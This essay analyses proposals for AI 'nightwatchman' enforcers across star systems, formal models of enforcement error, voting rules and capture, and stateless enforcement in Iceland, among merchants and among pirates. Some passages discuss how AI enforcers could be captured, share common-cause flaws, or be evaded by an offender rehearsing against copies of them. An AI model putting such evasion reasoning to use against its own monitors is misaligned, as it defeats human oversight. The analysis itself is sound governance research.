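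Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It would not trust any current government with these powers, because a system for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks provably secure AI with a precise remit will probably become possible.

There are reasons to doubt this. A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification. Engineers could write a specification for the operating system core seL4, but nobody has written one for suffering or for legitimate property. An enforcer that could recognise suffering in any possible computation would need very broad understanding, even if its orders were narrow, so it would be hard to prove anything about it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British programme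 on formal guarantees for AI, has turned towards moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) as a path to aligned AI. This does not show that formal guarantees are impossible, but nobody can rely on them yet.

Each nightwatchman is the central arbiter within its star system, but only on matters its code covers. No one there can challenge it, and it decides whether a new superintelligence is a threat. No single mind rules across star systems, but all the nightwatchmen apply the same code and accept changes from the same authorities, so together they would probably form a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

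Narrowing the arbiter's job improves on the Sysop if the limits hold. Copying the arbiter gives less protection than it seems to. A nightwatchman that went wrong would at first endanger only its own star system, but it would also approve that system's probes and supply the copies of itself that they carried. It could therefore spread its fault to unsettled stars by the same rule that was meant to spread the code. Putting two or three nightwatchmen of different design in each system, any of which could stop a launch, would reduce this danger but bring back the disputes of divided powers.

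### Who may change the code

Updates to the code would travel slowly. Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept new policies from "legitimate authorities", for example when everyone votes to add a prohibition or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. Signals take years to reach even the nearest star, so distant colonies would live under outdated versions of the code for a very long time, and the most distant would eventually receive no messages at all. A nightwatchman could not check a suspicious update with the authorities, so anyone who could forge their signature could command it.

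Forethought expects few updates, because scientists should have learned most of the relevant physics before anyone leaves. That reasoning applies better to rules about weapons than to moral rules. *The most important thing we'll ever do* observes that almost every past society committed serious moral errors, such as slavery and the oppression of women, and that people who settle space may irreversibly replicate their own. If the drafters wrongly decided that some class of digital mind could not suffer, a rigid code would spread that mistake to every settled star system.

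Powerful states have divided up lands they knew almost nothing about. *Carving up the future* recalls that Spain and Portugal agreed to partition the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. They had no maps, only accounts of a single voyage, and there was no consensus that he had found a new continent. The line they drew is why Brazilians speak Portuguese today. The night-watchman essay imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other powers its claims in Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy beyond the Earth. Hardly anyone would honour that treaty now, because its signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving away.

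The same essay cites the American Constitution as grounds for optimism that rival powers can agree on a mandate, since the states reached agreement despite their quarrel over the slave trade. But they did so partly by barring Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barring any earlier amendment of that clause. The enslaved had no say in that bargain, just as hidden digital minds would have no say in a treaty between superpowers. One of the powers might refuse to sign unless the treaty protected the owners of those minds.

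If a majority of minds can easily amend the code, however, a faction could gain control of it by copying itself fast enough to become the majority. A society could count all copies of a mind as one voter, but would then have to decide when a copy has changed enough to deserve its own vote. Weighting votes by power avoids that problem but gives the weak even less protection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly criticizes the international deal in *AI 2040*, under which a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, would decide which ways of training AI are unsafe. The critic argues that constitutions and contracts are supposed to constrain bargaining, whereas this deal only gives the strong a better-informed way to use force.

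The night-watchman essay would require a consensus of the major powers to amend or retire its system, which becomes much harder to reach as the number of parties grows. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a needed correction, five parties will all accept it about 59 per cent of the time, and fifty parties about once in two hundred attempts. Whoever benefits from a mistake can keep it in place with a single veto. War, though terrible, has sometimes broken such deadlocks, but the night watchman would prevent it. A commenter on the essay noted that if war is no longer the last resort, a great deal depends on what replaces it.

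Among humans, even a rigid constitution slowly changes, because judges die and their successors read the same words differently. Digital minds could prevent this change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

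Preserving the text is the easy part. A society could keep three copies of its constitution, regularly compare them and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. If a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in each copy between checks, the chance that two copies will be wrong about that bit is about three in a trillion. Keeping more copies makes the chance even lower.

Keeping the meaning of the rules fixed would require a reader who doesn't change. The society could save a mind that understood what the drafters intended, and start it from the same saved state for every dispute. This judge would never grow old, become corrupt or adopt a new fashion in morals. It would also forget what it learned in each case, so an argument that persuaded it once would have to persuade it again in the next. It would share any prejudice the drafters held. A later society might also come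 to see the court itself as immoral, because it would run on a digital mind that others start, put to work and erase.

The same methods could preserve a ban on torture or an owner's right to torture. They show that permanent rule is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. But if people expect the rules to become permanent soon, they have a reason to gain as much as possible beforehand. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* warns that this would encourage reckless bets and resistance to safety measures that might delay their gains. The essay is about wealth because the scenario lets people sell their claims to space for assets on Earth, which could make present inequality permanent. Someone with a thousand galaxies might be able to live about a thousand times longer than someone with one.

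One proposal would forbid people to sell their shares, whereas the Inheritance Day plan allows sales. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for state companies, and many sold them cheaply to the few people who ended up controlling the companies. A ban would prevent that, but it is itself a rigid rule that would block trades that benefit both sides. *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights will survive the Singularity at all. Nightwatchmen could preserve those rights, but whoever had the best claims when the code took effect would gain most.

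Several proposals aim to delay permanent decisions. The essay on inequality proposes allocating the nearest thousand light years now and leaving each more distant shell to a later civic process or competition, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds. A reader of Forethought's note suggested staying within the solar system, increasing everybody's resources tenfold at a time and studying what went wrong before each new step. Both plans need an enforcer strong enough to hold back anyone who will not wait. The night-watchman essay gives its system that task, in the hope that wiser people will later amend or retire it. It also advises against naming the United States or China in the rules for amendment, since either might be unimportant in a hundred years.

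The philosopher Will MacAskill would fix a process rather than an outcome. As the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises his view, society should aim for a good intermediate state from which it can steer itself. On this view, the American constitutional convention is a model because it locked in a way of deliberating that left room for experiment. A process still needs rules about who takes part. If a future society's convention admits only the owners of computers, many rounds of careful deliberation may never take account of the minds running on those computers.

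Drafters who know little about superintelligence also have reason to keep its constitution short. But a short text leaves more to interpretation, which gives more power to whoever interprets it. Anthropic, an AI company, already trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it writes and revises itself. This is convenient while the models are new and the document is probably full of mistakes, but the same arrangement would be dangerous with an enforcer that nobody could resist.

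A society could let a simple majority add a protection to its code but require near-unanimity to remove one. Once somebody had noticed the hidden minds and got them protected, their owners could not easily undo it. But the code would tend to grow, and Forethought fears that a code that covers too much would close off moral and social progress. A faction could also disguise a seizure of power as a protection, for instance by proposing that its own inspectors guard the minds in everybody else's computers.

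## What formal models say about abuse and error

Limits that stop an inspector from spying on computer owners may also make him miss victims. Economists have modelled similar trade-offs in governments, constitutions and firms. They were writing about human officials and managers, but much of their mathematics applies to any decision makers who can be selfish or mistaken.

### Disorder and dictatorship

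Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, divide the dangers to people and their property into two kinds. Disorder is harm by private parties, such as theft, murder and broken agreements, and dictatorship is harm by the state and its agents, such as seizing property. Bribery can add to either. A polluter who pays an inspector to ignore the pollution adds to disorder, while an official who invents a harmful rule so that people will pay to escape it adds to dictatorship.

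A state with more power to stop private wrongs also has more power to commit its own. Djankov and colleagues plot this tradeoff as a curve, with losses from dictatorship on one axis and losses from disorder on the other. Each point is an institution that leaves as little disorder as possible for a given amount of dictatorship. The best institution has the smallest total loss.

One example is the sale of company shares, where sellers may lie to investors. A society can rely on the sellers' concern for their reputation, let cheated investors sue, have a regulator inspect the books, or let only the state sell shares. Each option gives officials more power than the one before. In invented figures, the losses from disorder under the four options might be 50, 25, 12 and 8, and the losses from dictatorship 0, 5, 12 and 30, for totals of 50, 30, 24 and 38. The regulator has the lowest total loss,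 although letting only the state sell shares leaves less disorder.

The Sysop is at the far end of this range, and Sandberg's society of scattered, self-governing minds is near the other. The best point on the range for a society depends partly on how easily the strong can bully its courts. Djankov and colleagues compare medieval England with medieval France, where local magnates could subvert any local court. France therefore had more to gain from judges employed by the king, even though they gave him more scope for abuse. It ended up with both more dictatorship and more disorder than England. By the same reasoning, a society whose members could easily outwit its courts would have a stronger case for a powerful enforcer.

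The discussion of prisons is closer to the case of hidden, suffering minds. It cites an argument that the state should own prisons because private jailers might mistreat inmates, who have few legal rights and cannot count on markets, courts or regulators to protect them. This argument supports direct public control of some places where minds cannot defend themselves, but it assumes the state is a better jailer than a private firm.

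Djankov and colleagues normally assume that each increase in state power removes less disorder than the one before, but they acknowledge that this can fail, since price controls can increase both official abuse and bribery. The assumption may also fail for an arbiter. An arbiter too weak to defeat a coalition of its subjects might stop few aggressors but still oppress individuals, so a moderately strong arbiter could be worse than either none or a supreme one. Djankov and colleagues say that only evidence about particular countries and industries can settle which design is efficient, and nobody has comparable evidence about superhuman societies.

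### How many must agree

Another way to restrain an enforcer is to require other people's consent. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They consider the question from the position of a member who does not know which future decisions will go against him.

This member faces two kinds of costs. External costs are his losses from other people's decisions. They fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity because he can veto anything that hurts him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first and then steeply, because a group that needs only a few votes can ignore a member who makes extravagant demands and ask somebody else, while under unanimity each member can hold out for the entire gain. The best rule requires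 the number of votes that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

At one extreme, any member can commit the whole group to an action. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order road repairs at public expense. In a town of a hundred taxpayers, a resident might order a repair that costs $10,000 and is worth $1,000 to him, because his share of the bill is only $100. They stress that this rule is worse for the average resident than giving one named commissioner the power to order repairs. A society where any mind could order a search at everyone's expense might similarly be worse for most of its members than one with a single arbiter.

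A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, accepts that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of reaching a decision count. Superhuman minds might negotiate much faster than people, which would make it more practical to require wider consent, but they could still hold out for a larger share. Delay could also do far more harm to victims whose minds run fast.

Buchanan and Tullock think people will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights, since those decisions could hurt them most. Such a rule would give the owner of hidden minds a veto over freeing them. Unanimity protects only voters from harm from collective decisions, and the hidden minds have no vote. The model can be used to choose rules that protect voters from one another, but it doesn't settle who should have a vote.

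### A second chance or a second hurdle

Even enforcers who want the same thing can disagree about the facts. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study how an organisation combines the judgments of people who make honest mistakes. Their decision makers accept or reject projects, some good and some bad. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, which may accept it. In a hierarchy, a project must pass a lower office and then a higher one.

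If each decision maker accepts a given project with probability *p*, a polyarchy of two accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*), and a hierarchy of two accepts it with probability *p*². The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does.

The same formulas apply to enforcement if a proposed sanction counts as a project, and a sanction against someone who broke a norm counts as a good project. Take two enforcers who would each sanction 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 10 per cent of innocent ones. If either can act alone, they sanction 96 per cent of the guilty and 19 per cent of the innocent. If both must agree, they sanction 64 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent.

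The two arrangements give different results only when the enforcers disagree. In this example they disagree about 32 per cent of guilty suspects and 18 per cent of innocent ones. If there are as many guilty suspects as innocent ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad, sanctioning when they disagree is better. Under the same two conditions, this is true whenever an enforcer is more likely to let a guilty suspect go than to sanction an innocent one.

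The results so far assume that enforcers apply the same standard under both arrangements. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in the working-paper version, also let decision makers choose how strict to be. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check what it accepts and that another firm may already have rejected some of the projects it sees, so it demands stronger evidence than an office in a hierarchy does. In one worked case, this adjustment reverses an earlier result, so that the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad instead of when most are good. By analogy, adding a second judge could make the first less careful, which would remove some of the expected protection. But an enforcer that wanted to abuse its power would have no reason to become stricter when it could act alone.

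### Five enforcers

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to a committee of *n* members that acts when at least *k* of them approve. If each member approves independently with probability *p*, the chance that the committee acts is the sum, from *j* = *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

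Suppose five independent enforcers each judge every case, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The voting rule then determines how often the group convicts innocent suspects and how often it clears guilty ones.

| Votes needed to sanction | Innocent suspects sanctioned | Guilty suspects missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
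| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

If any one of five enforcers may act alone, the group sanctions 4.9 per cent of innocent suspects and misses almost no violations. If all five must agree, it misses 4.9 per cent of violations and sanctions almost no innocent suspects. Under a majority rule, both error rates are about 0.001 per cent, a thousandth of a single enforcer's error rate.

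A majority rule is not always best, because most suspects may be innocent and one kind of error may be much worse than the other. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes the best rule as the smallest number of approvals at which acting does more good than harm on average. In the example, an enforcer is 99 times as likely to accuse a guilty owner as an innocent one, so each vote to sanction multiplies the odds of guilt by 99 and each vote against divides them by 99.

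If one computer owner in 10,000 is guilty, an owner the enforcers condemn by three votes to two has only about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. A vote of four to one raises this to about 99 per cent. Requiring only three votes makes sense if missing a violation is more than about a hundred times as bad as sanctioning an innocent owner, and requiring only two makes sense if it is more than about a million times as bad. Some would judge it that bad when one computer may hold several million victims, even though an owner with only two votes against him would almost certainly be innocent. The formula gives the best rule only after somebody has decided how bad each error is.

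### Acting alone for the common good

Letting any one enforcer act alone creates a problem known in ethics as the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that well-meaning agents who each act on their own judgment will go ahead with a harmful project too often. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the project, just as an auction goes to the bidder who most overestimates the prize. Anders Sandberg had previously argued against the Sysop.

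The 2013 working paper gives the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, each agent estimates a project's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The project might be a pre-emptive strike on a star system that some enforcers suspect of building a weapon. The chance that at least one agent goes wrong rises with the number of agents, as it does with the aggressors in Yudkowsky's argument for a single arbiter. If the project's true value is below zero by the typical size of an error, one agent would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and about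 97 per cent with twenty.

The agents could share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. They could also become more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which projects vary in value by about as much as the estimates err. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four agents, only if it is at least as large as the typical error. A third remedy is to let one agent decide. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse.

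This gives some support to a central arbiter, since a single decision maker would wrongly order the strike 16 per cent of the time instead of 50. But a majority of five equally good decision makers would do so only about 3 per cent of the time. The tallest-person rule also offers no protection if that person is biased.

Vetoes produce the same problem in reverse. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays among the dead. An enforcer with a veto could likewise block a rescue while trying to help.

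Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. By the same reasoning, the curse matters less when an enforcer makes an arrest, which a court can review, than when it destroys a star system, which nobody can undo.

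Acting alone can also be right when the majority is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. People who hid escaped slaves in the United States defied both the law and many of their neighbours. The model assumes that errors are random and centre on the truth. But if most enforcers regard digital minds as mere property, a lone dissenter may be the only one who recognises them as victims.

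### Captured enforcers

The arithmetic is the same if some enforcers are corrupt instead of mistaken. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of capturing each of the five enforcers. If any one may act alone, the attacker has a 4.9 per cent chance of being able to sanction whomever it likes. If all must agree, it has the same chance of being able to protect a friend from every sanction. Under majority rule, it needs three enforcers for either purpose, and its chance of capturing that many is about 0.001 per cent.

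An honest enforcer with a 1 per cent error rate makes a mistake in one case out of a hundred, whereas a 1 per cent chance of capture is a chance that the enforcer will be untrustworthy in every case the attacker cares about. An attacker who captures a majority can cause thousands of abuses, even if capture was unlikely.

Capturing fewer than three enforcers still helps the attacker, because honest mistakes by the others can supply the missing votes. If one captured enforcer always votes to sanction, the chance of a majority vote against an innocent suspect rises about sixtyfold, to 0.06 per cent. With two captured enforcers the chance is about 3 per cent, and with three it is 100 per cent. A society that noticed a jump in wrongful sanctions might therefore detect an attack before the attacker had full control, provided it could later identify who had been innocent.

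All these figures assume that captures are independent. If two enforcers run similar software, the chance of capturing both is much higher than one in ten thousand.

### Errors with a common cause

With enough independent enforcers, majority decisions could in theory be almost always correct. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) makes the general point that a suitable arrangement of decision makers can eliminate error if each does better than chance, but that cost prevents this. Extra enforcers might be cheap if they are software. The more serious obstacle is that their errors may not be independent.

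In the example of five enforcers, if a tenth of each one's errors come from a cause that affects all five at once, such as a flaw in a shared design, all five will err together in 0.1 per cent of cases. Independent mistakes still add less than 0.001 per cent, so the majority's error rate is about 0.1 per cent. This is ten times lower than one enforcer's rate, instead of the thousand times lower it would be if all errors were independent.

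Adding more enforcers hardly helps, because a thousand of them would still all be wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases. Making their designs more different helps a great deal, because if only a hundredth of each enforcer's errors had a common cause, the majority would be wrong in about 0.011 per cent of cases. Shared errors also weaken the more extreme rules. If any one enforcer can act alone, five with independent errors miss one guilty suspect in ten billion, but five with a tenth of their errors in common miss one in a thousand.

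These fractions are only illustrations. Nobody can derive the true figure from a model, though researchers can measure how often existing AI systems make the same mistakes.

Communication can also create shared errors. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member of a committee can report only yes or no, because people cannot pass on everything they know. Superhuman minds might exchange all their evidence before voting, and could then notice a crime that none of them would have recognised alone. But a false report could mislead them all at once. Sah warns that people who share information can contaminate one another's judgment. This danger may be more serious among more persuasive minds.

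A badly drafted rule is a shared error that no vote among enforcers can correct, because all who apply it faithfully will agree.

### One design or many

Sah applies similar reasoning to governments. He compares a society's rulers to investment managers of unknown ability who each manage an equal share of its wealth. With more managers, the average result stays the same but results vary less, because a good manager partly offsets a bad one. A dictatorship may do very well or very badly. If it does badly enough to ruin the country, later rulers may be unable to repair the damage for a long time.

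Careful selection of rulers helps less than one might expect, because candidates learn how to pass the test and the qualities a society needs can change faster than its methods of selection. Succession may also make the quality of rule vary more. Sah reports that an organisation's quality varies more when fewer managers choose the successors, since one bad choice leads to many others. A local enforcer that decides which new superintelligences may exist, as Forethought's nightwatchman would, has this power of selection over its whole star system.

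The comparison with investment managers assumes that one manager's losses do not spread to the others. Forethought's choice between identical and varied nightwatchmen also depends on whether failures spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each design of local enforcer has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. If every star system uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them fail. If a hundred independent designs each guard a hundredth of the systems, the chance that at least one design fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

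Whether one design or a hundred is safer depends on how far the harm from a failure spreads. If one rogue system can destroy everything, for example by triggering false vacuum decay, a hundred designs are far more dangerous than one. If the harm stays local, a hundred are safer, because the civilisation will lose one hundredth of its systems on average and almost certainly not all of them. If each failure has some chance of spreading everywhere, and people care only about avoiding total destruction, a hundred designs are better when that chance is below about 1 per cent.

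Every star system could also have the same three independent designs, acting by majority. Enforcement would then fail only if at least two designs were flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03 per cent. This is safer than using one design everywhere, even though every system still has the same weaknesses. If a tenth of the flaws have a common cause, the probability rises to about 0.12 per cent. These figures assume that two sound enforcers can stop a flawed one. If the flawed one can overpower them, each added design makes failure more likely.

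### Small risks over long periods

Risk accumulates over long periods as it does over large numbers of designs. An enforcer with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of failing within a thousand years. Over a million years, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. This is the same figure as for the hundred designs because the average number of failures is one in both cases.

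To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a hundred million over a million years, or one in a hundred trillion over a trillion years. Any constant risk, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually, but the total can stay low if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at one in a million and halves every century, the total over all time is only about 0.02 per cent. To achieve this, the enforcer would have to keep improving, and the improvements could introduce new flaws.

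Whether a failed enforcer can be replaced may matter more than how often enforcers fail. If enforcers fail once in a million years on average and others take ten years to replace a failed one, a given star system is without proper enforcement about 0.001 per cent of the time. If nobody can replace it, the failure is permanent. A central arbiter that nobody can replace might therefore cause more harm in the long run than smaller enforcers, even if it fails much less often than any of them. Replacement doesn't help, though, if a failure kills everyone at once.

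### Offenders who can practise

The error rates in these examples are averages over ordinary cases, but a clever offender will look for an unusual one. Suppose each of the five enforcers misses 1 per cent of the possible ways to hide suffering minds, and which methods each one misses is independent of the others. About one method in 100,000 will then get past a majority. An owner who picks a method at random will almost certainly fail, but an owner with copies of the enforcers can test a million methods in private and expect to find about ten that work.

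Secret designs would prevent this, but they would also make a captured enforcer harder to detect, as hidden code would among separate branches. The enforcers could instead change their methods often and at random, so that a trick that worked in rehearsal might fail when it was used. Frequent changes would also introduce new flaws, and the society would have to trust whoever made the changes.

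## Human societies that enforced rules without a central authority

From about 930 until the 1260s, Iceland had a parliament and courts but no king, army or police. Its only public official, the lawspeaker, recited a third of the laws from memory each year. Whoever won a lawsuit had to enforce the verdict himself. Friedman studied this society in a 1979 essay, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, and later used it as evidence that something like his market in protection could work.

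### Iceland's courts

Victims and their neighbours detected most offences. Icelanders also expected a killer to announce what he had done, and considered a secret killing far more shameful than an open one. The victim or his heirs then took the case to a court of farmers whom the chieftains had nominated. The usual penalty was a fine paid to the victim's side. If the offender refused to pay, the court could outlaw him, and anyone could then kill him with impunity.

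A victim too weak to collect a fine could give or sell his claim to someone stronger. Friedman thought this protected the poor, because the buyer could gain money and reputation by winning. A powerful offender might fight back, but each person he injured could also sue him and add to the coalition against him.

In *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, the historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson argues that the courts mattered less than private arbitration. A chieftain who won a verdict against an equally strong rival might be unable to enforce it, so chieftains used lawsuits mainly to put pressure on each other. In arbitration, both sides agreed by handshake to accept the result and usually named equal numbers of arbitrators. If two arbitrators could not agree, they drew lots. Arbitrators could impose only fines unless the parties had agreed to more. Sigurðsson believes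 that arbitration settled almost all major disputes, most of them within weeks or months. He criticises the historians Jesse Byock and William Miller for treating it as just one method among many.

Around 1180 in Iceland, the wife of a chieftain named Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Páll's side let Sturla set his own compensation, and he demanded the value of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loftsson, the most powerful chieftain in the country, who forced Sturla to accept an eighth of that. Jón also gave Sturla gifts and fostered Sturla's son Snorri. The settlement prevented a feud, but it depended on a man stronger than either party choosing to intervene.

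An earlier dispute of Sturla's went much worse. A chieftain named Einarr accused one of Sturla's in-laws of fathering his sister's child. The man denied it and carried a hot iron to prove his innocence. The bishop judged from the result that he was telling the truth and fined Einarr, but the man was in fact the father. When Einarr learned this, he and Sturla took each other to court, and each was sentenced to three years' exile. They seized each other's property, Einarr burned Sturla's farm, and in 1171 they fought a battle. Jón Loftsson and another leading chieftain settled the dispute in 1172, about fourteen years after it began.

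Most Icelanders had few rights in this system. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, reports that about 4,560 farmers had full political rights in the early twelfth century, out of roughly 60,000 people. Servants had to follow their master's chieftain. Anyone could castrate or even kill an able-bodied vagrant without legal liability, and slave owners had absolute power over their slaves, so the right to sell a claim did not help these victims, who had no claim under the law.

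Newborn children were in the same position, with nobody to bargain for them. In 999 or 1000, Christians and heathens in Iceland came close to civil war, and both sides agreed to let the lawspeaker decide the country's religion. He ruled that everyone must become Christian but that parents could still leave unwanted infants outdoors to die. The compromise kept the peace, and Icelanders ended the exception a few years later.

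### From chieftains to lords

Iceland had 36 chieftaincies, later 39. By law, a farmer could leave his chieftain for another, although one who rented his farm from a chieftain would have found that harder. A chieftaincy was private property that its holder could sell, give away or leave to an heir, and one man could control several. By 1220 a few families dominated most of the country, and Sigurðsson counts only about seven chieftains. If all chieftains were equal, one who broke the law would need 19 allies to outnumber the rest when there were 39 chieftains, but only three when there were seven.

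*From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson, 2016) traces the change partly to the Church. In 1096 or 1097 the parliament adopted a tithe, Iceland's first real tax, which paid for an organisation that divided the country into territories. *Viking Age Iceland* (2022) emphasises the wealth that chieftains gained by controlling church property. In 1190 the archbishop in Norway banned priests from holding chieftaincies, and some old families chose the Church over their chieftaincies, which left their rivals with less competition for power. That year a man who controlled two chieftaincies abolished the local spring assembly, saying he wanted to avoid conflict there. A single lord ruled the region from then on.

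Historians disagree about when power in Iceland began to concentrate. *Viking Age Iceland* holds that the system prevented chieftains from gaining control of large territories until the late twelfth century. Sigurðsson (2017), in *Friendship between Chieftains*, sees power slowly concentrating over the whole period.

From 1235 the lords fought one another fiercely. Several sought help from King Hákon of Norway, who demanded their chieftaincies in return. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted Norwegian rule. Friedman estimated that even in the violent half-century before Norwegian rule, the fighting killed about the same share of the population each year as murder did in the United States when he wrote. Norwegian rule brought peace, but the leading men, who once had to protect their followers to keep them, now prosecuted them for the king.

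Iceland's history partly supports Nozick's prediction of a dominant agency in each territory. Each region ended up with a single lord, and when the lords could not defeat one another they turned to a common judge. But Nozick expected the dominant agency to grow because clients preferred it, through steps that violate nobody's rights, as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* summarises them. Iceland's lords grew through inheritance, marriage and force, and they made farmers pay tolls in sheep and cheese. Unlike customers in Friedman's market, unhappy farmers could not hire a new firm, because the number of chieftaincies was nearly fixed. Iceland is therefore good evidence that power can become concentrated without a central authority, though it took over two centuries, but poor evidence that this happens by consent.

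### Merchants who warned one another

Merchants may be able to enforce rules just by warning one another, without the strong ally that an Icelandic victim needed. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's storeroom for old papers. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who sold them and was supposed to send back the money.

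The economist Avner Greif argued that these merchants kept agents honest by sharing information. If an agent cheated one of them, all of them stopped employing him. Suppose an agent can steal 100 and each merchant's future business is worth 10 to him. A boycott by his victim alone costs him 10, but a boycott by twenty merchants costs him 200, so he does better by staying honest.

Greif also explained why merchants who had lost nothing would also shun a cheat. An agent known for cheating expects little future work, so he has less to lose by stealing again, and an employer would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. Merchants therefore shun the cheat out of self-interest, whereas the players in Axelrod's simulation lost points whenever they punished someone.

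In one of Greif's examples, from about 1055, word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily refused to deal with him until he had compensated the trader. This kind of punishment depends on accurate news, but a distant merchant could not easily tell whether an agent had stolen his goods or lost them at sea. A false report in a few letters could also turn everyone against an honest agent.

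The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce contracts with their agents. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2008, they also wrote that the traders did business with outsiders. But they accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally.

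Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that many of the legal actions his critics cited had nothing to do with trade. He argued from quantitative and documentary evidence that courts played only a marginal part in controlling overseas agents.

Both sides agree that reputation helped enforce the rules, but courts also existed, so the case cannot show that reputation alone would have been enough. According to Greif, the traders declined because Egypt's rulers forced them out of long-distance trade in the late twelfth century, not because of cheating.

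### Pirates under written articles

Pirates could not take disputes to court, because the court would have hanged them. In a 2007 article, the economist Peter Leeson described how crews of the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries managed without courts. antidismal's *Governance without government* (2008) gives an average crew of about 80 men, based on Leeson's figures for 37 ships between 1716 and 1726.

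A pirate captain had complete command in battle, when arguing could get everyone killed. At other times the quartermaster handed out food, divided the plunder and punished offenders. Crews elected both men and could remove them. Leeson, quoted by Econlib, explains that the crew also controlled the quartermaster through written articles, which set out the rules he could enforce. The articles covered theft, the division of plunder and compensation for men injured in battle.

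A thief on a crowded ship had few places to hide what he took. Under the articles of Bartholomew Roberts's pirate crew, the men were to leave a crewmate on a deserted shore if he kept back even a dollar's worth of the common plunder. If he robbed a shipmate, they were to slit his nose and ears before putting him ashore.

Leeson traces these arrangements to ownership. Merchant ships belonged to investors on land, who gave captains great power so that sailors would not steal or shirk. Pirates had stolen their ships and owned them together, so they could choose officers who served the crew. The historian Marcus Rediker gives more weight to sailors' anger at merchant captains' brutality. The two explanations are compatible, but Leeson's is more useful for comparing enforcement systems because it suggests that crews restrained their officers well when the people bound by the rules also owned the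 ship.

Pirate crews used separate powers and elections to protect themselves from their own officers, but they had no such reason to restrain how anyone treated outsiders. Around 1720 Edward England's crew removed him as captain after he spared the captain of a captured merchant ship. *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724) reports that in January 1722 Roberts's men wanted to burn a slave ship whose captain would not pay a ransom. Unchaining the captives would have taken too long, so the pirates set fire to the ship with eighty captives on board.

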